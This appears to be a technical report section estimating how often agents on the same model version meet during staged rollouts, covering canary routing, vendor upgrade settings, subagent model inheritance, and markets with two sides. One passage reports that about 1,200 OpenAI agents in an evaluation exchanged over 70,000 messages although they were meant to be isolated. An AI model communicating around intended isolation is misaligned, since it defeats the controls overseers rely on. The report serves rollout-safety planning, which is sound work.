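The ride-hailing company Uber has described a design of this kind for its microservices, small programs that call one another to complete a task. *Multi-Tenancy in a Microservice Architecture* (Gud, 2019) describes the same design, which works in three steps.

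1. A request enters through a gateway, which attaches a tag to it. The tag for a canary request might be "product-bar/production/canary". The gateway can select canary requests by type of user, product or location.
2. Each service that handles the request must copy the tag to any further requests it makes as part of the same work.
3. Routing software reads the tag, either when a service makes a call or when the call arrives, and directs canary traffic to the canary copy of the service if there is one.

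Suppose an operator applied this design to agents. The gateway tags 5% of incoming tasks, and the agents on a tagged task all use the new version. If every encounter takes place within a task, 5% of encounters are new-new and F = 1, even though an engineer could truthfully say that the system splits traffic by request. The effect on groups is much greater. A task with nine agents has a 5% chance of using only new-version agents, which would almost never happen under random mixing. (An agent that passes its own model on to the subagents it starts has a similar effect.)

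When hand-offs lose the version tag, the new version's share falls among receivers but not among senders. Suppose 5% of senders have the tag, one hand-off in five drops it, and the router sends untagged calls to the old version. The new version then makes up 5% of senders and 4% of receivers. If senders and receivers were paired at random, both would be the new version in 0.2% of encounters, but under this routing both are in 4%. In a long chain of agents, the new version's share would fall at every hand-off, so near the end it would handle much less than the nominal 5% of calls.

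Tags can also affect encounters that happen through files. Gud recommends attaching them to stored data and queued messages. Operators can keep all the data together with labels or store the data for each kind of traffic separately. With separate storage, new-version agents would read only files that other new-version agents had written. If the tag applies only to live requests, an old-version agent may later read a file that a new-version agent wrote, making the encounter mixed.

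Uber's design predates today's LLM agents, and neither description covers how often agent systems use anything similar. An operator can find out what its own system does by checking whether the routing decision happens at the gateway or at each model call.

### Pinned versions and automatic upgrades

Customers often choose versions themselves, and their choices vary by organisation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes each model ID as a pinned version with fixed weights, so an updated model gets a new ID. Some models from before the 4.6 generation also have aliases, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, that Anthropic can repoint to a newer snapshot. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic said it typically moved aliases within a week of a new release and recommended specific versions for production software.

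A customer with a pinned version upgrades when someone edits the version ID. If all the customer's agents read the ID from one configuration file, they switch together and F inside the tenant is 1 across the fleet. If each team has its own file, the tenant runs a mix of versions for a while, as in the middle rows of the Wahlund table. Customers who use an alias switch when the vendor repoints it, whether or not they are ready.

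An agent's behaviour can change even when its model ID is fixed. Anthropic keeps the weights constant but can change the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic for sampling the output. Such a change could spread through a fleet in stages, with its own pattern of assortment, while every log showed the same model ID.

Microsoft documents its upgrade rules in more detail. It sells models from OpenAI and other companies through its Azure cloud. Each customer creates one or more deployments, which are named instances of a model that the customer's software calls. Microsoft's *Working with models* lists three settings for standard deployments.

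| Setting | When a new default version appears | When the current version retires |
|---|---|---|
| OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable | Upgrades within two weeks | Upgrades to the default version |
| OnceCurrentVersionExpired | Keeps its version | Upgrades to the default version |
| NoAutoUpgrade | Keeps its version | Stops working |

A deployment with no setting behaves as the second row describes. Microsoft applies the policy to each deployment separately, so a single tenant can have some agents that upgrade early and others that wait.

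The difference matters as soon as a new default appears. Suppose deployments with the first setting account for 30% of endpoints, and w = 0.6. If each tenant uses one setting throughout, the same-version rate after two weeks is 9% + 0.6 × 21% = 21.6%. If every tenant has the same 30% mix of settings and its agents pair up at random, the rate is 9%. In both cases, the vendor sees p = 30% and has made no random assignment.

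Retiring a model version can move many customers to a new one at once. According to Microsoft, automatic upgrades then proceed region by region on a published schedule. When two versions of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, standard deployments that used them moved to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had not been available as a standard deployment before, and the upgrade added it in all eight regions that had offered the two old versions. A third version of GPT-4o stayed in service because it had a later retirement date. A company with agents on both a retired version and the third version could therefore have had some agents moved to GPT-5.1 while the rest stayed on GPT-4o.

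Such an upgrade can also merge version groups. Suppose one retiring version has 3% of endpoints and another has 7%. Under random mixing, 0.09% of encounters join two agents on the first version, 0.49% join two on the second, and 0.42% join one of each. After both groups move to the same replacement, all of these become same-version encounters, for a total of 1%.

Provisioned deployments, for which customers reserve capacity, don't upgrade automatically. Customers can create a second deployment and transfer traffic at their own pace, or ask Azure to migrate an existing one in place. An in-place migration takes 20 to 30 minutes, during which the deployment keeps working while its traffic moves to the new version. The tenant therefore runs a mix of versions so briefly that a daily average would barely show it.

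Microsoft's release schedule also sorts customers by version. A new model usually becomes available first in deployments that can process data anywhere in the world, and last in those that keep data in one region. Twelve months after a model's launch, new customers can no longer deploy it, but existing ones can. Organisations with strict rules on data location will therefore tend to have older versions, and recent customers newer ones. If organisations of the same kind also do business with each other, F will be positive between tenants too, although Microsoft's documentation contains no data on this. Government clouds typically support one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap between versions. Outside that overlap, when two agents there use the same model, they nearly always use the same version.

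Some customers let software pick a model for each request. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) describes Microsoft's router, which balances cost against quality by default. A recent update added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family to its pool and removed four models that had reached end of life. Customers with default settings got the new pool automatically, but those who had chosen their own subset of models did not get the additions.

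A router of this kind decides separately for each request, but its decisions aren't independent because they depend on the text. Two agents that discuss the same difficult contract may both get the stronger model, which would make F positive. A planning agent and a worker that handles simple steps may regularly get different models, which would make F negative. The announcement of the update included no measurements, so either effect is possible. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so customers can check.

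### Launches restricted to selected organisations

A vendor may also limit a new model to organisations it has chosen. In 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview as a research preview for defensive cybersecurity work under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, access is by invitation only.

In an invitation-only launch, the new version's share is zero at every uninvited organisation, so the variance between tenants is high from the start. Suppose the invited organisations account for 1% of endpoints, run only the new model, and keep 60% of their encounters inside. If their outside partners are random, the same-version rate is about 0.6%, or 60 times p². If half of their outside encounters are with other invited organisations, the rate rises to 0.8%. This is plausible when a vendor selects organisations from one field, because they may already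 work together.

An invited organisation may use the new model for only some of its agents. If the model runs 20% of them and the organisation's agents pair up at random, only 4% of its internal encounters are between two agents running the new model. Restricted access also makes the early encounters less representative. Agents that look for security flaws have different tools and instructions from agents that book travel, so even many same-version encounters between security agents may be weak evidence about encounters between booking agents.

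### Customer share and endpoint share

The new version's share of customers can differ widely from p, its share of encounter endpoints. If 5% of customers have the new version and they generate 20% of endpoints, the random-mixing estimate is 4%. With w = 0.6, the true rate is 13.6%, about 54 times the 0.25% a planner would get by squaring the customer share.

Early adopters may well be heavy users, since a company that runs many agents has more to gain from a better model and more staff to test it. But a cautious vendor might start with small accounts, and then the share of tenants would overstate the share of endpoints. If 5% of tenants generate only 0.5% of endpoints, the random-mixing estimate is 0.0025%.

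Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing shows that a few customers can provide a large share of a vendor's revenue. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that the five biggest customers provided about 25% of revenue between January and September 2026, and that none provided more than 10%. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September. Five customers are about 0.04% of that group, and an even smaller share of all customers.

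Revenue is only a rough proxy for endpoints. Prices differ between models, a customer may pay for a lot of work that involves only one agent, and one paying customer may run agents for many others. About 48% of the revenue came through cloud providers, which have their own accounts and upgrade schedules.

Even so, concentration on this scale would make the new version's share of endpoints, p, unpredictable when a router hashes by tenant. Suppose five tenants generate 5% of endpoints each and thousands of small ones generate the rest. A router that gives every tenant a 5% chance of the new version misses all five large tenants 77% of the time, and p is then about 3.75%. If it selects exactly one of them, p is about 8.75%. The random-mixing estimate is 0.14% in the first case and 0.77% in the second, but the rollout dashboard would show 5% of customers in both.

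The share can also change while the list of upgraded tenants does not. ITPro reports that Anthropic's two biggest customers each made up 12% of revenue in 2025, but no customer exceeded 10% in the first nine months of 2026. A planner who weights tenants by their endpoints therefore needs recent traffic figures for each stage.

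## Pipelines run by a single operator

An agent with a large task, called the lead, often starts other agents, called subagents or workers, to do parts of it. All the agents in a run (one execution of the whole pipeline) belong to one operator, so one configuration usually determines their models. If the workers take their model from the lead, both agents in every encounter use the same version, even when the new version has only 1% of traffic. If the operator gives the workers a different model, a lead and its worker never match, even after a full release.

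### How Claude Code chooses a subagent's model

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the agent in the user's main conversation acts as the lead, according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026. The lead writes a message describing a side task, such as searching a large body of code, and Claude Code starts a subagent with that message. The subagent usually doesn't see the rest of the conversation. It does the work and returns a report, so each delegation involves at least two encounters, one in each direction.

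Claude Code looks for the subagent's model in four places and uses the first one it finds:

1. the model that the lead names when it starts the subagent
2. the model field in the subagent's definition, a text file that also contains its instructions
3. an environment variable, which can set one default for many subagents
4. the model of the agent that started the subagent

Setting the definition's model field to "inherit" has the same effect as the fourth rule. A custom subagent with no model settings therefore runs on its parent's model.

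Anthropic's model families, from cheapest to most expensive, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. A lead agent on Opus and a subagent on Haiku are therefore never a same-version pair. Within a family, versions match by default. If the lead runs on Opus 4.7 and a subagent's model is set to "opus", the subagent also runs on Opus 4.7, even if a newer Opus exists. The operator has to enter a full model ID to use two versions of Opus in one run.

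Because the lead can name a model for a subagent, the share of same-version encounters depends partly on how the lead chooses models, which may change between versions. Suppose the old version names Haiku for 20% of its subagents and the new version names it for 50%, while the rest inherit the lead's model. Someone relying on the old version's logs would expect 80% of encounters in new-version runs to be same-version, but the true figure would be 50%.

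### Groups in which every agent is new

If a lead agent's four subagents inherit its model and 5% of runs use the new version, all five agents run the new version in 5% of runs. If the system instead drew each agent's version independently, with a 5% chance of the new one, this would happen in 0.05⁵ of runs, or about 3 in 10 million. Over a million runs, an operator would expect 50,000 all-new groups with inheritance and would probably see none with independent draws.

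The five agents form ten pairs, four between the lead and a worker and six between two workers. The two kinds of pair can have very different same-version rates, as the table shows for a new version at a 5% share. The table assumes that all pairs of the same kind exchange equally many messages. In many pipelines, workers exchange no messages with each other, so only the lead-to-worker column matters.

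| Arrangement | New-new rate, lead to worker | New-new rate, worker to worker | Runs with all five agents new |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers inherit the lead's model | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Each agent gets its own random draw | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.00003% |
| Three workers inherit, one runs a different model | 3.75% | 2.5% | 0 |
| All workers run a different model, and the new version is theirs | 0 | 5% | 0 |
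| All workers run a different model, and the new version is the lead's | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Inheritance makes an early rollout stage far more informative about group faults. If a fault needs five new-version agents in one group, a 5% rollout produces such a group in one of every 20 runs under inheritance, but in one of every 3.2 million under independent draws. The fault therefore also reaches users sooner, and a vendor can't count on a 5% stage to keep all-new groups rare.

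This effect is just as strong in larger groups. A run with 15 inheriting agents is still all-new 5% of the time. But the number of subagents can change p, the new version's share of encounter endpoints, if some versions delegate more readily than others. Suppose old-version leads start three subagents per run and new-version leads start five. If the new version leads 5% of runs and all subagents inherit their lead's version, the new version has 8.1% of endpoints, and 8.1% of encounters are new-new.

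Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that early agents sometimes started 50 subagents for simple queries. If a new version handled 5% of runs and started 50 subagents in each, while the old version started three, the new version would produce 47% of all encounters. Anthropic responded by adding rules to the prompts that called for one agent for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and sometimes more than ten for complex research.

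### Subagents of subagents

Since June 2026, subagents in Claude Code have been able to start their own subagents. The release that introduced this, Anthropic's *v2.1.172*, allowed five levels of subagents. By November the default was three, and users could change it. If the lead and every subagent above the lowest level each start two subagents, a run has 15 agents with three levels and 63 with five.

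A separate limit prevents the lead and its subagents from starting more subagents once 20 are running in a session, though a few features can exceed it. A lead with 20 subagents makes 21 agents and 210 pairs, only 20 of which consist of an agent and its parent.

A nested subagent inherits its model from its immediate parent, which can create same-version encounters inside a mixed run. Suppose a lead on Opus starts a reviewer on Haiku, and the reviewer starts five subagents to check its findings, which by default also run on Haiku. The run then has one Opus-Haiku pair and five Haiku-Haiku pairs. If a new version of Haiku handles the Haiku work in 5% of such runs and every pair exchanges the same number of messages, 4.2% of encounters are between two agents on the new Haiku.

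In July 2026, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* listed the main conversation's model as the final fallback for every subagent. Under that rule, the five checkers would run on Opus and all six pairs would be mixed, so the new Haiku would never meet another instance of itself. A planner who overlooked the few words that distinguish the two rules in the documentation could misestimate the same-version rate by its full amount.

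### The Explore subagent

Claude Code also has built-in subagents, including Explore, which searches and reads code but can't edit it. Explore normally runs on the same model as the main conversation. If that model is Fable, Explore switches to Opus for users who connect with a Claude subscription or an account on Anthropic's developer console, but stays on Fable for those who connect through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry.

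Suppose two companies run the same pipeline with a Fable lead and four subagents, two of which are Explore. One company uses Anthropic directly and the other uses Bedrock. When a new version of Fable reaches 5% of runs at each company, both agents are the new version in 2.5% of lead-to-subagent encounters at the first company and 5% at the second. Neither company chose this difference, and neither could find it by reading the subagents' definitions.

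Users can replace the built-in Explore with their own definition and give it any model. They can also set two environment variables to force nearly all subagents onto one model. If they choose the lead's model, nearly every encounter in the run is between agents of the same version. If they choose a different model, the lead can meet its own version only among the few subagents that the setting doesn't cover.

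### Client updates that change the rate

The rules above are recent. Anthropic's documentation from 27 October 2025 gave Sonnet as the default for custom subagents, and users had to enter "inherit" to get the lead's model. Catherine Wu, Claude Code's product manager, said that its default model was Sonnet 4.5 and that Explore ran on Haiku 4.5, in a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. A user who kept the defaults would therefore have had a Sonnet lead, Sonnet custom subagents and a Haiku Explore. If the user switched the lead to Opus, every subagent would have run on a different model from the lead unless its definition specified otherwise.

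| Rule | October 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom subagent with no model settings | Sonnet | Main conversation's model | Parent's model |
| Explore | Haiku 4.5 | Main conversation's model, but no higher than Opus on Anthropic's own service | Main conversation's model, except that Fable may become Opus |
| Place of the environment variable in the order | Not listed | First | Third |
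| Levels of subagents | One | Five, fixed | Three, adjustable |

The change to Explore came on 1 July 2026 with Anthropic's *v2.1.198*, an update to the client (the program on the user's computer) that needed no new model. The default for custom subagents changed at some point between October 2025 and mid-July 2026, and the order of the settings changed between mid-July and late November.

Suppose all leads run on Opus, and a new version of Opus has 5% of runs. Explore receives 60% of delegations, and the other 40% go to subagents that inherit the lead's model. While Explore runs on Haiku, only 40% of encounters in a new-version run are between two new-version agents, so such encounters make up 2% of the fleet's total. If an update makes Explore inherit the lead's model too, that rate rises to 5%, even though the new version's share of runs hasn't changed.

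Squaring p would capture only part of the change. The new version has 3.5% of endpoints before the update, because Haiku runs Explore's end of each encounter, and 5% afterwards. This raises the random-mixing estimate from 0.12% to 0.25%, but the assortment coefficient F also rises, from 0.56 to 1. Users install client updates at different times, so the fleet contains both patterns for a while. A planner comparing two rollout stages needs to know the client version in each.

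The new order of settings can have a similar effect on an operator that hasn't edited anything. Suppose a company's subagent definitions say "inherit", and in July it set the environment variable to Haiku. The variable overrode the definitions at that time, so the subagents ran on Haiku under an Opus lead, and no lead-to-worker encounter was same-version. By November the definitions overrode the variable. With no change to the company's files, the subagents then inherited Opus from the lead, and all those encounters became same-version.

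Claude Code can also run agent teams, in which a lead supervises other full sessions called teammates. On 17 August, Anthropic (2026) removed the setting for a default teammate model, and teammates now use the lead's model unless the lead names another when it starts them. On 9 November, Fable 5.2 became the default Fable model. People on the Pro and Max plans who had selected Fable 5.1 moved to the new default immediately, while those on Team and Enterprise plans moved only when their organisation allowed it. On all of these plans, a lead and the teammates using its model changed version together, much as they do when a router assigns versions by tenant.

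### Similar rules in Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has comparable rules but different defaults. According to a support reply in the forum thread *Did something change with subagents in the last day or two?*, ordinary subagents inherit the parent's model, while the Explore subagent defaults to Composer, Cursor's own family of models. The user who started the thread had noticed that most subagents were suddenly running on Composer without being told to, but support couldn't confirm that anything had changed.

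The customer's price plan also affects the rate. According to another reply, in *Cursor subagent default model*, the built-in subagents use Composer on free plans and older pricing unless the customer turns on Max Mode, a more expensive option that lets them inherit the lead agent's model. Two customers with the same lead model can therefore have same-version rates of 0% and 100% in their lead-to-worker encounters because they pay differently.

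Settings may also fail to take effect. In *Parent agent overrides subagent model settings by explicitly passing model*, a user had selected Composer 2.5 for Explore, but the lead agent specified a version of Claude Opus when it started the background workers, and they ran on that instead. Cursor replied that this was a known bug. A configuration file is therefore weak evidence of which versions met, and a planner should check the model recorded for each call. These threads cover only a few users' experiences and don't show how common any arrangement is.

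### Mixed pipelines

Anthropic's 2025 research system is a well-documented pipeline whose subagents did not inherit the lead agent's model. The lead, running Claude Opus 4, planned the research and started three to five subagents in parallel, each running Claude Sonnet 4. The subagents searched and reported back, and another agent then added citations. The system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests, so an operator can have good reasons unrelated to rollouts for mixing models.

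Every encounter between the lead and a subagent paired Opus with Sonnet. The subagents couldn't coordinate with each other, so the only other encounters were in the citation step. Sonnet 4 accounted for half of the endpoints, so random mixing would pair two Sonnet 4 agents in 25% of encounters. The actual same-version rate was zero, and F was −1.

If Anthropic had moved 5% of runs in such a system to a new version of Sonnet, the new version would have had 2.5% of endpoints. The estimate would then be about 0.06%, although the true rate would still be zero. The error would grow to 25 percentage points at full release. A fault that requires two copies of the new Sonnet to communicate couldn't occur unless the pipeline changed, so until then the operator would neither find it nor need to.

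Copies can have joint effects even when the same-version rate is zero. Each run of the research system used several copies of Sonnet to work on parts of one question. Anthropic describes an early case in which one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. It attributes the overlap to vague instructions from the lead agent, and the case doesn't show that different models would have divided the work better. But the two subagents never communicated, so a count of encounters would not have revealed the problem. The rate at which all workers in a group run the same version is therefore worth recording separately.

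A single operator's pipeline can also mix vendors. In a bug report titled *Grok 4.5 using wrong subagent model*, a Cursor user describes a lead agent on xAI's Grok 4.5 whose subagents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The user hadn't intended this and had selected Composer for the Explore subagent. In such a run, the lead can't meet a worker of its own version.

A more deliberate design would be to have another vendor's model review the work. Suppose a lead and four inheriting workers run the new version in 5% of runs, and a reviewer from another vendor exchanges drafts with the lead. If all five pairs exchange equally many messages, the same-version rate is 4%, because the reviewer's encounters are always mixed. If the reviewer instead exchanges drafts with each of the four workers, again with equal messages per pair, half of all encounters are mixed and the rate is 2.5%. The rate falls to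 zero only if the new version's agents have no contact with each other. The reviewer's vendor may also be rolling out a new version, on an unrelated schedule.

Mixed pipelines can also become uniform temporarily. Claude Code lets users list fallback models, and a subagent whose model is unavailable continues on the first listed model that accepts the request. Suppose a company normally uses an Opus lead with Haiku workers and has put Opus first on the list. During a Haiku outage, every worker moves to Opus and every lead-to-worker encounter becomes same-version. A fault that arises when two copies of Opus interact could then first appear during the outage, months after Opus reached full release.

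An organisation's list of permitted models can also cause a subagent to run on its parent's model. This happens when the subagent's setting names a model family that the list excludes entirely and the environment variable supplies no alternative.

### Encounters between workers

Workers in Claude Code normally report only to the agent that started them. If a user asks for two subagents in sequence, the first returns its results to the lead, which passes the relevant parts to the second. With an Opus lead and two Sonnet workers, text from one Sonnet agent can influence the other, but every encounter, as defined in this report, is between Opus and Sonnet. Whether a fault that arises between two Sonnet copies could still occur when the text passes through the lead probably depends on how closely the lead repeats what the first worker wrote.

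Some setups let subagents contact each other directly. In Claude Code, a subagent that has the messaging tool receives a list of the other named agents in the session and can write to them. In a pipeline that mixes models, such contact can move the rate of same-version encounters from below the random-mixing estimate to above it. For example, an Opus lead and four Sonnet workers form ten pairs, six of which are Sonnet-Sonnet. If all pairs exchange equally many messages and a new version of Sonnet is used in 5% of runs, 3% of encounters are between two agents of the new version. That is about 19 times the random-mixing estimate of 0.16%, which is based on the new version's 4% share of endpoints. If the workers did not message each other, the true rate would be zero.

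Versions can also meet through files. A subagent in Claude Code can have a memory directory that persists across conversations, where it keeps notes on the code and on past problems. Anthropic recommends storing these notes with the project so that a team can share them. When the subagent moves to a new version, it reads notes that the old version wrote. These encounters are mixed even if every live message in the run is between copies of the new version. Early in a rollout, the new version works mostly from the old version's notes. Its own notes make up a larger share as it adds to them, so faults that build up when it relies on its own notes may take weeks to appear.

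A fork is a subagent that starts with its parent's whole conversation, instructions, tools and model. By default, Claude can start forks without the user asking. In the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, identical prompts partly explained why copies of some models crowded onto one server. Forks share far more than a prompt, so they may be especially likely to make the same choice, although each receives its own task and the experiment did not include forks. An operator testing for group faults could include runs with several forks, because two agents with the same version but different histories are a milder test.

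### Old and new pipelines side by side

An operator also updates its own code, which includes the agents' prompts, their tools and the logic that connects them. If the code also specifies the model, an update can change the model too. Agents may run for hours, and an update can arrive mid-task. Anthropic says this is why it couldn't move every agent in its research system to a new version at once. It uses rainbow deployments, which keep the old and new versions running while traffic gradually shifts to the new one.

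If each run finishes on the code it started with, its agents don't change version partway through. If all workers also inherit their version, agents in a run meet only agents of the same version, so F is 1 for encounters inside runs. Old and new agents meet only if their runs share something, such as a memory directory or a message queue.

When runs are long, the new version's share of runs in progress lags behind the router's setting. Suppose every run lasts ten hours, runs start at a steady pace, and the operator begins to send 5% of new runs to the new version. The new version has 0.5% of the runs in progress after one hour and reaches 5% after ten. If run lengths vary, the last old-version runs to finish are the longest, and these may well have the most subagents. A dashboard that counts runs started would show neither effect.

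A simpler deployment changes a shared configuration file, and each new subagent reads the current model from it. Suppose the file changes when a lead has started two of its four workers. The lead and the first two workers stay on the old version, while the last two get the new one. The lead then forms two old-old pairs and two mixed pairs with its workers. A new-new encounter occurs only if the last two workers exchange work directly. For the first hours after the change, a fleet of long runs can have many new-version agents but few or no new-new encounters. Inheritance avoids this because each worker takes its model from the lead that started it.

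### Encounters outside customer traffic

Vendors also run large numbers of agents themselves, for example in tests of unreleased models. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to an investigation published in August by the AI evaluation organisation METR. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, so an estimate based on the intended design would have put the encounter rate at zero.

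The total is about 58 messages and files per agent. The number of encounters could be much higher, because the agents used a shared board, and each time another agent reads a post counts as a separate encounter. The totals don't show whether all the agents ran one version. If they did, every encounter was between agents of the same version. If they were split evenly between two versions and mixed at random, half of the encounters were between agents of the same version, a quarter within each version.

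None of these encounters would appear in a vendor's figures for customer traffic. A version with no customer traffic can still meet itself thousands of times in an evaluation. Such encounters may reveal faults before the first rollout stage, but they are limited evidence about other customers' pipelines, as are encounters during an invitation-only launch.

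## Encounters between agents of different operators

When a retailer's purchasing agent writes to a supplier's sales agent, each company has chosen its own vendor, model and upgrade schedule, and no shared account or configuration file sets both agents' versions. The two versions are therefore closer to independent draws than those of agents in the same pipeline. The fraction of encounters in which both agents run a version with population share p can still differ from p² if trading partners tend to use the same vendor, if buyers and sellers use different models, or if agents choose their own partners.

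### Vendor shares and the same-version rate

Two agents can run the same version only if they use the same vendor. Suppose three vendors have 50%, 30% and 20% of endpoints. Under random mixing, both agents use the first vendor in 25% of encounters, the second in 9% and the third in 4%, so they share a vendor in 38% of encounters. This figure is the sum of the squared shares, which economists use to measure market concentration. The chance that both agents run the same version is lower, at 9.5% if each vendor's agents divide evenly among four versions.

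Suppose the largest vendor, which has half of all endpoints, releases a new version that reaches 10% of its agents. The new version's share of all endpoints, p, is then 5%, so the random-mixing estimate of how often two agents on that version meet is p², or 0.25% of encounters. If agents of different vendors never meet, half of all encounters are between two of this vendor's agents, and 1% of those are between two agents on the new version. The true rate is then 0.5% of all encounters, twice the random-mixing estimate.

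More generally, if a vendor has a share s of endpoints and the new version makes up a share q of the vendor's agents, then p = sq. With complete separation, the same-version rate is sq², or p²/s. This is the Wahlund effect again, with vendors in place of tenants. The effect is stronger for small vendors. For a vendor with 5% of endpoints, the rate would be 20p².

Complete separation is unrealistic. If both agents are certain to share a vendor in 20% of encounters and have independent vendors in the rest, the rate in the example is 0.3%. For a large vendor, this effect is small compared with that of splitting a rollout by tenant, which gave 12.4 times p² in an earlier example. But it doesn't fade as the rollout proceeds. At full release, when the new version has half of all endpoints, complete separation still doubles the rate from 25% to 50%.

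### Published figures on vendor shares

The most recent figures come from Ramp, which processes card and invoice payments for more than 70,000 US businesses. According to Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, 43.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic in September 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 55.9% paid at least one AI vendor. At least 28.5% must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is about half of those that paid any AI vendor. The two vendors' percentages can't be squared and added, because many firms count towards both. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out that Ramp's index doesn't measure how much each firm uses or spends.

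The investment firm Menlo Ventures published usage shares in 2025 that don't overlap, but they have other weaknesses. TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) reports that they came from a survey of 150 technical decision-makers and that Menlo has invested substantially in Anthropic. According to heise online's *Changing of the guard*, they also exclude consumer products, and OpenAI's share had halved from 50% in two years. Aigazine's *Anthropic captures 40% of enterprise LLM market* gives higher shares for 2025 as a whole, but it is a secondary report. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, also a survey by an investor, puts OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%.

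| What the figures count | Shares | Sum of squared shares |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that paid the vendor, September 2026 | Anthropic 43.8%, OpenAI 40.6% | None, because the firms overlap |
| Enterprise usage, mid-2025 | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta 9%, DeepSeek 1% | 0.21–0.23 |
| Enterprise usage, 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21%, Meta 8% | 0.28 |
| Enterprise spending | OpenAI about 56% | 0.31–0.51 |

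The ranges allow for the vendors whose shares are missing. None of these figures is a count of agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) comes closer. It covers 30 widely used agent products and finds that nearly all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, but it gives every product equal weight, whether it has a thousand users or a million. If all agents used only three vendors, the sum of the squared shares would be at least one third.

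A planner also needs the new version's share of its own vendor's traffic. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports this share by tokens (the units of text that models process) and by spending. In its first month, Anthropic's Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of spending. If two Anthropic agents meet at random, the chance that both run Fable 5 is 0.36% by the token share and 1.3% by the spending share. These estimates differ by a factor of 3.6, while complete separation of vendors would multiply the rate by only 2.5 for a vendor with 40% of the market. The sample leans towards technology firms, and neither measure counts encounters.

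### What draws operators to one vendor

Companies that trade with each other can end up with the same AI vendor without intending to. If a supplier and its customer use the same office software, both may rely on the assistant bundled with it. Default models on cloud platforms and in coding tools have a similar effect. In a marketplace that admits only agents built on one vendor's models, every encounter is between agents that share a vendor.

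Trading partners may also resemble each other. Ramp Economics Lab's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of this 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. If each business's share of the agents in encounters matched its share of this revenue, 64% of encounters would be between two agents from this 1%, even under random mixing. Agents of a new version popular with these companies could therefore meet each other often even if most businesses had never used it.

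A communication channel can be tied to a vendor too. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) studies Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and ranks its agents by how often they fall on the shortest path between two others. The second-ranked agent says it helps agents "connect securely with each other through ClaudeConnect". The name suggests a service for Claude agents, though it is unclear from the description whether other agents can join.

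Other pressures work against sorting by vendor. The heaviest AI spenders buy from several vendors, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026). If every company divided its agents among vendors in proportion to market share, 38% of encounters in the three-vendor example would be between agents from the same vendor, regardless of which companies dealt with each other. Ramp also found in July that 6.1% of businesses using AI paid for platforms that serve open-source models and some Chinese ones.

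Shared protocols make it easier for agents from different vendors to communicate. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) list Google's Agent2Agent and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol among those that let agents contact each other directly. To avoid "walled gardens", they let any agent in their simulated marketplace find and write to any other. Payment data can't show which pressures are stronger, because they record what each firm buys but not whom its agents deal with.

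### Markets with two sides

In many markets, each encounter pairs a consumer's agent with a business's agent. Suppose 9% of consumers' agents and 1% of businesses' agents run the new version. If agents are paired at random across the market, both run it in 9% × 1% = 0.09% of encounters. A planner who pooled the two sides would find that 5% of agents run it and predict 5% × 5% = 0.25%.

The two shares are 4 percentage points above and below their average of 5%, so their product is (5% + 4%) × (5% − 4%) = 0.25% − 0.16% = 0.09%. The 0.16% is the variance of the two shares. The Wahlund effect adds such a variance to p², but here it is subtracted because every encounter is between a consumer's agent and a business's agent. If a tenth of encounters were between two consumers' agents and another tenth between two businesses' agents, the rate would rise to 0.15%.

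The two sides of a market are likely to run different models if their work calls for different kinds. Customer support accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026, up from 0.8% in June. Ramp Economics Lab considers such work a good candidate for cheaper, faster models. If consumers' assistants run a vendor's largest model and shops' agents run its smallest, an agent using a new version of either model would never meet that version on the other side of the market, even after full release.

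How often two versions meet depends on how many contacts each agent makes as well as how many agents run each version, and some agents make far more contacts than others. Bansal and colleagues' marketplace had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses selling Mexican food or contractors' services. Most models wrote to only a small fraction of the businesses in their search results, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them. Suppose a new version runs 5% of consumers' agents and each writes to 100 businesses, while old-version agents each write to five. Consumers' agents running the new version would then take part in 51% of the encounters with businesses.

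Reply speed can affect who completes a sale just as much. In the same experiments, customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a quick reply gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

Suppose that during a rollout, 10% of businesses' agents run a new version that always replies first. Each customer asks three businesses at random and accepts the first offer. A business on the new version then wins the order whenever at least one of the three runs it, which happens 27% of the time. If 9% of customers' agents also run the new version, both agents run it in 2.4% of orders, compared with 0.9% of enquiries.

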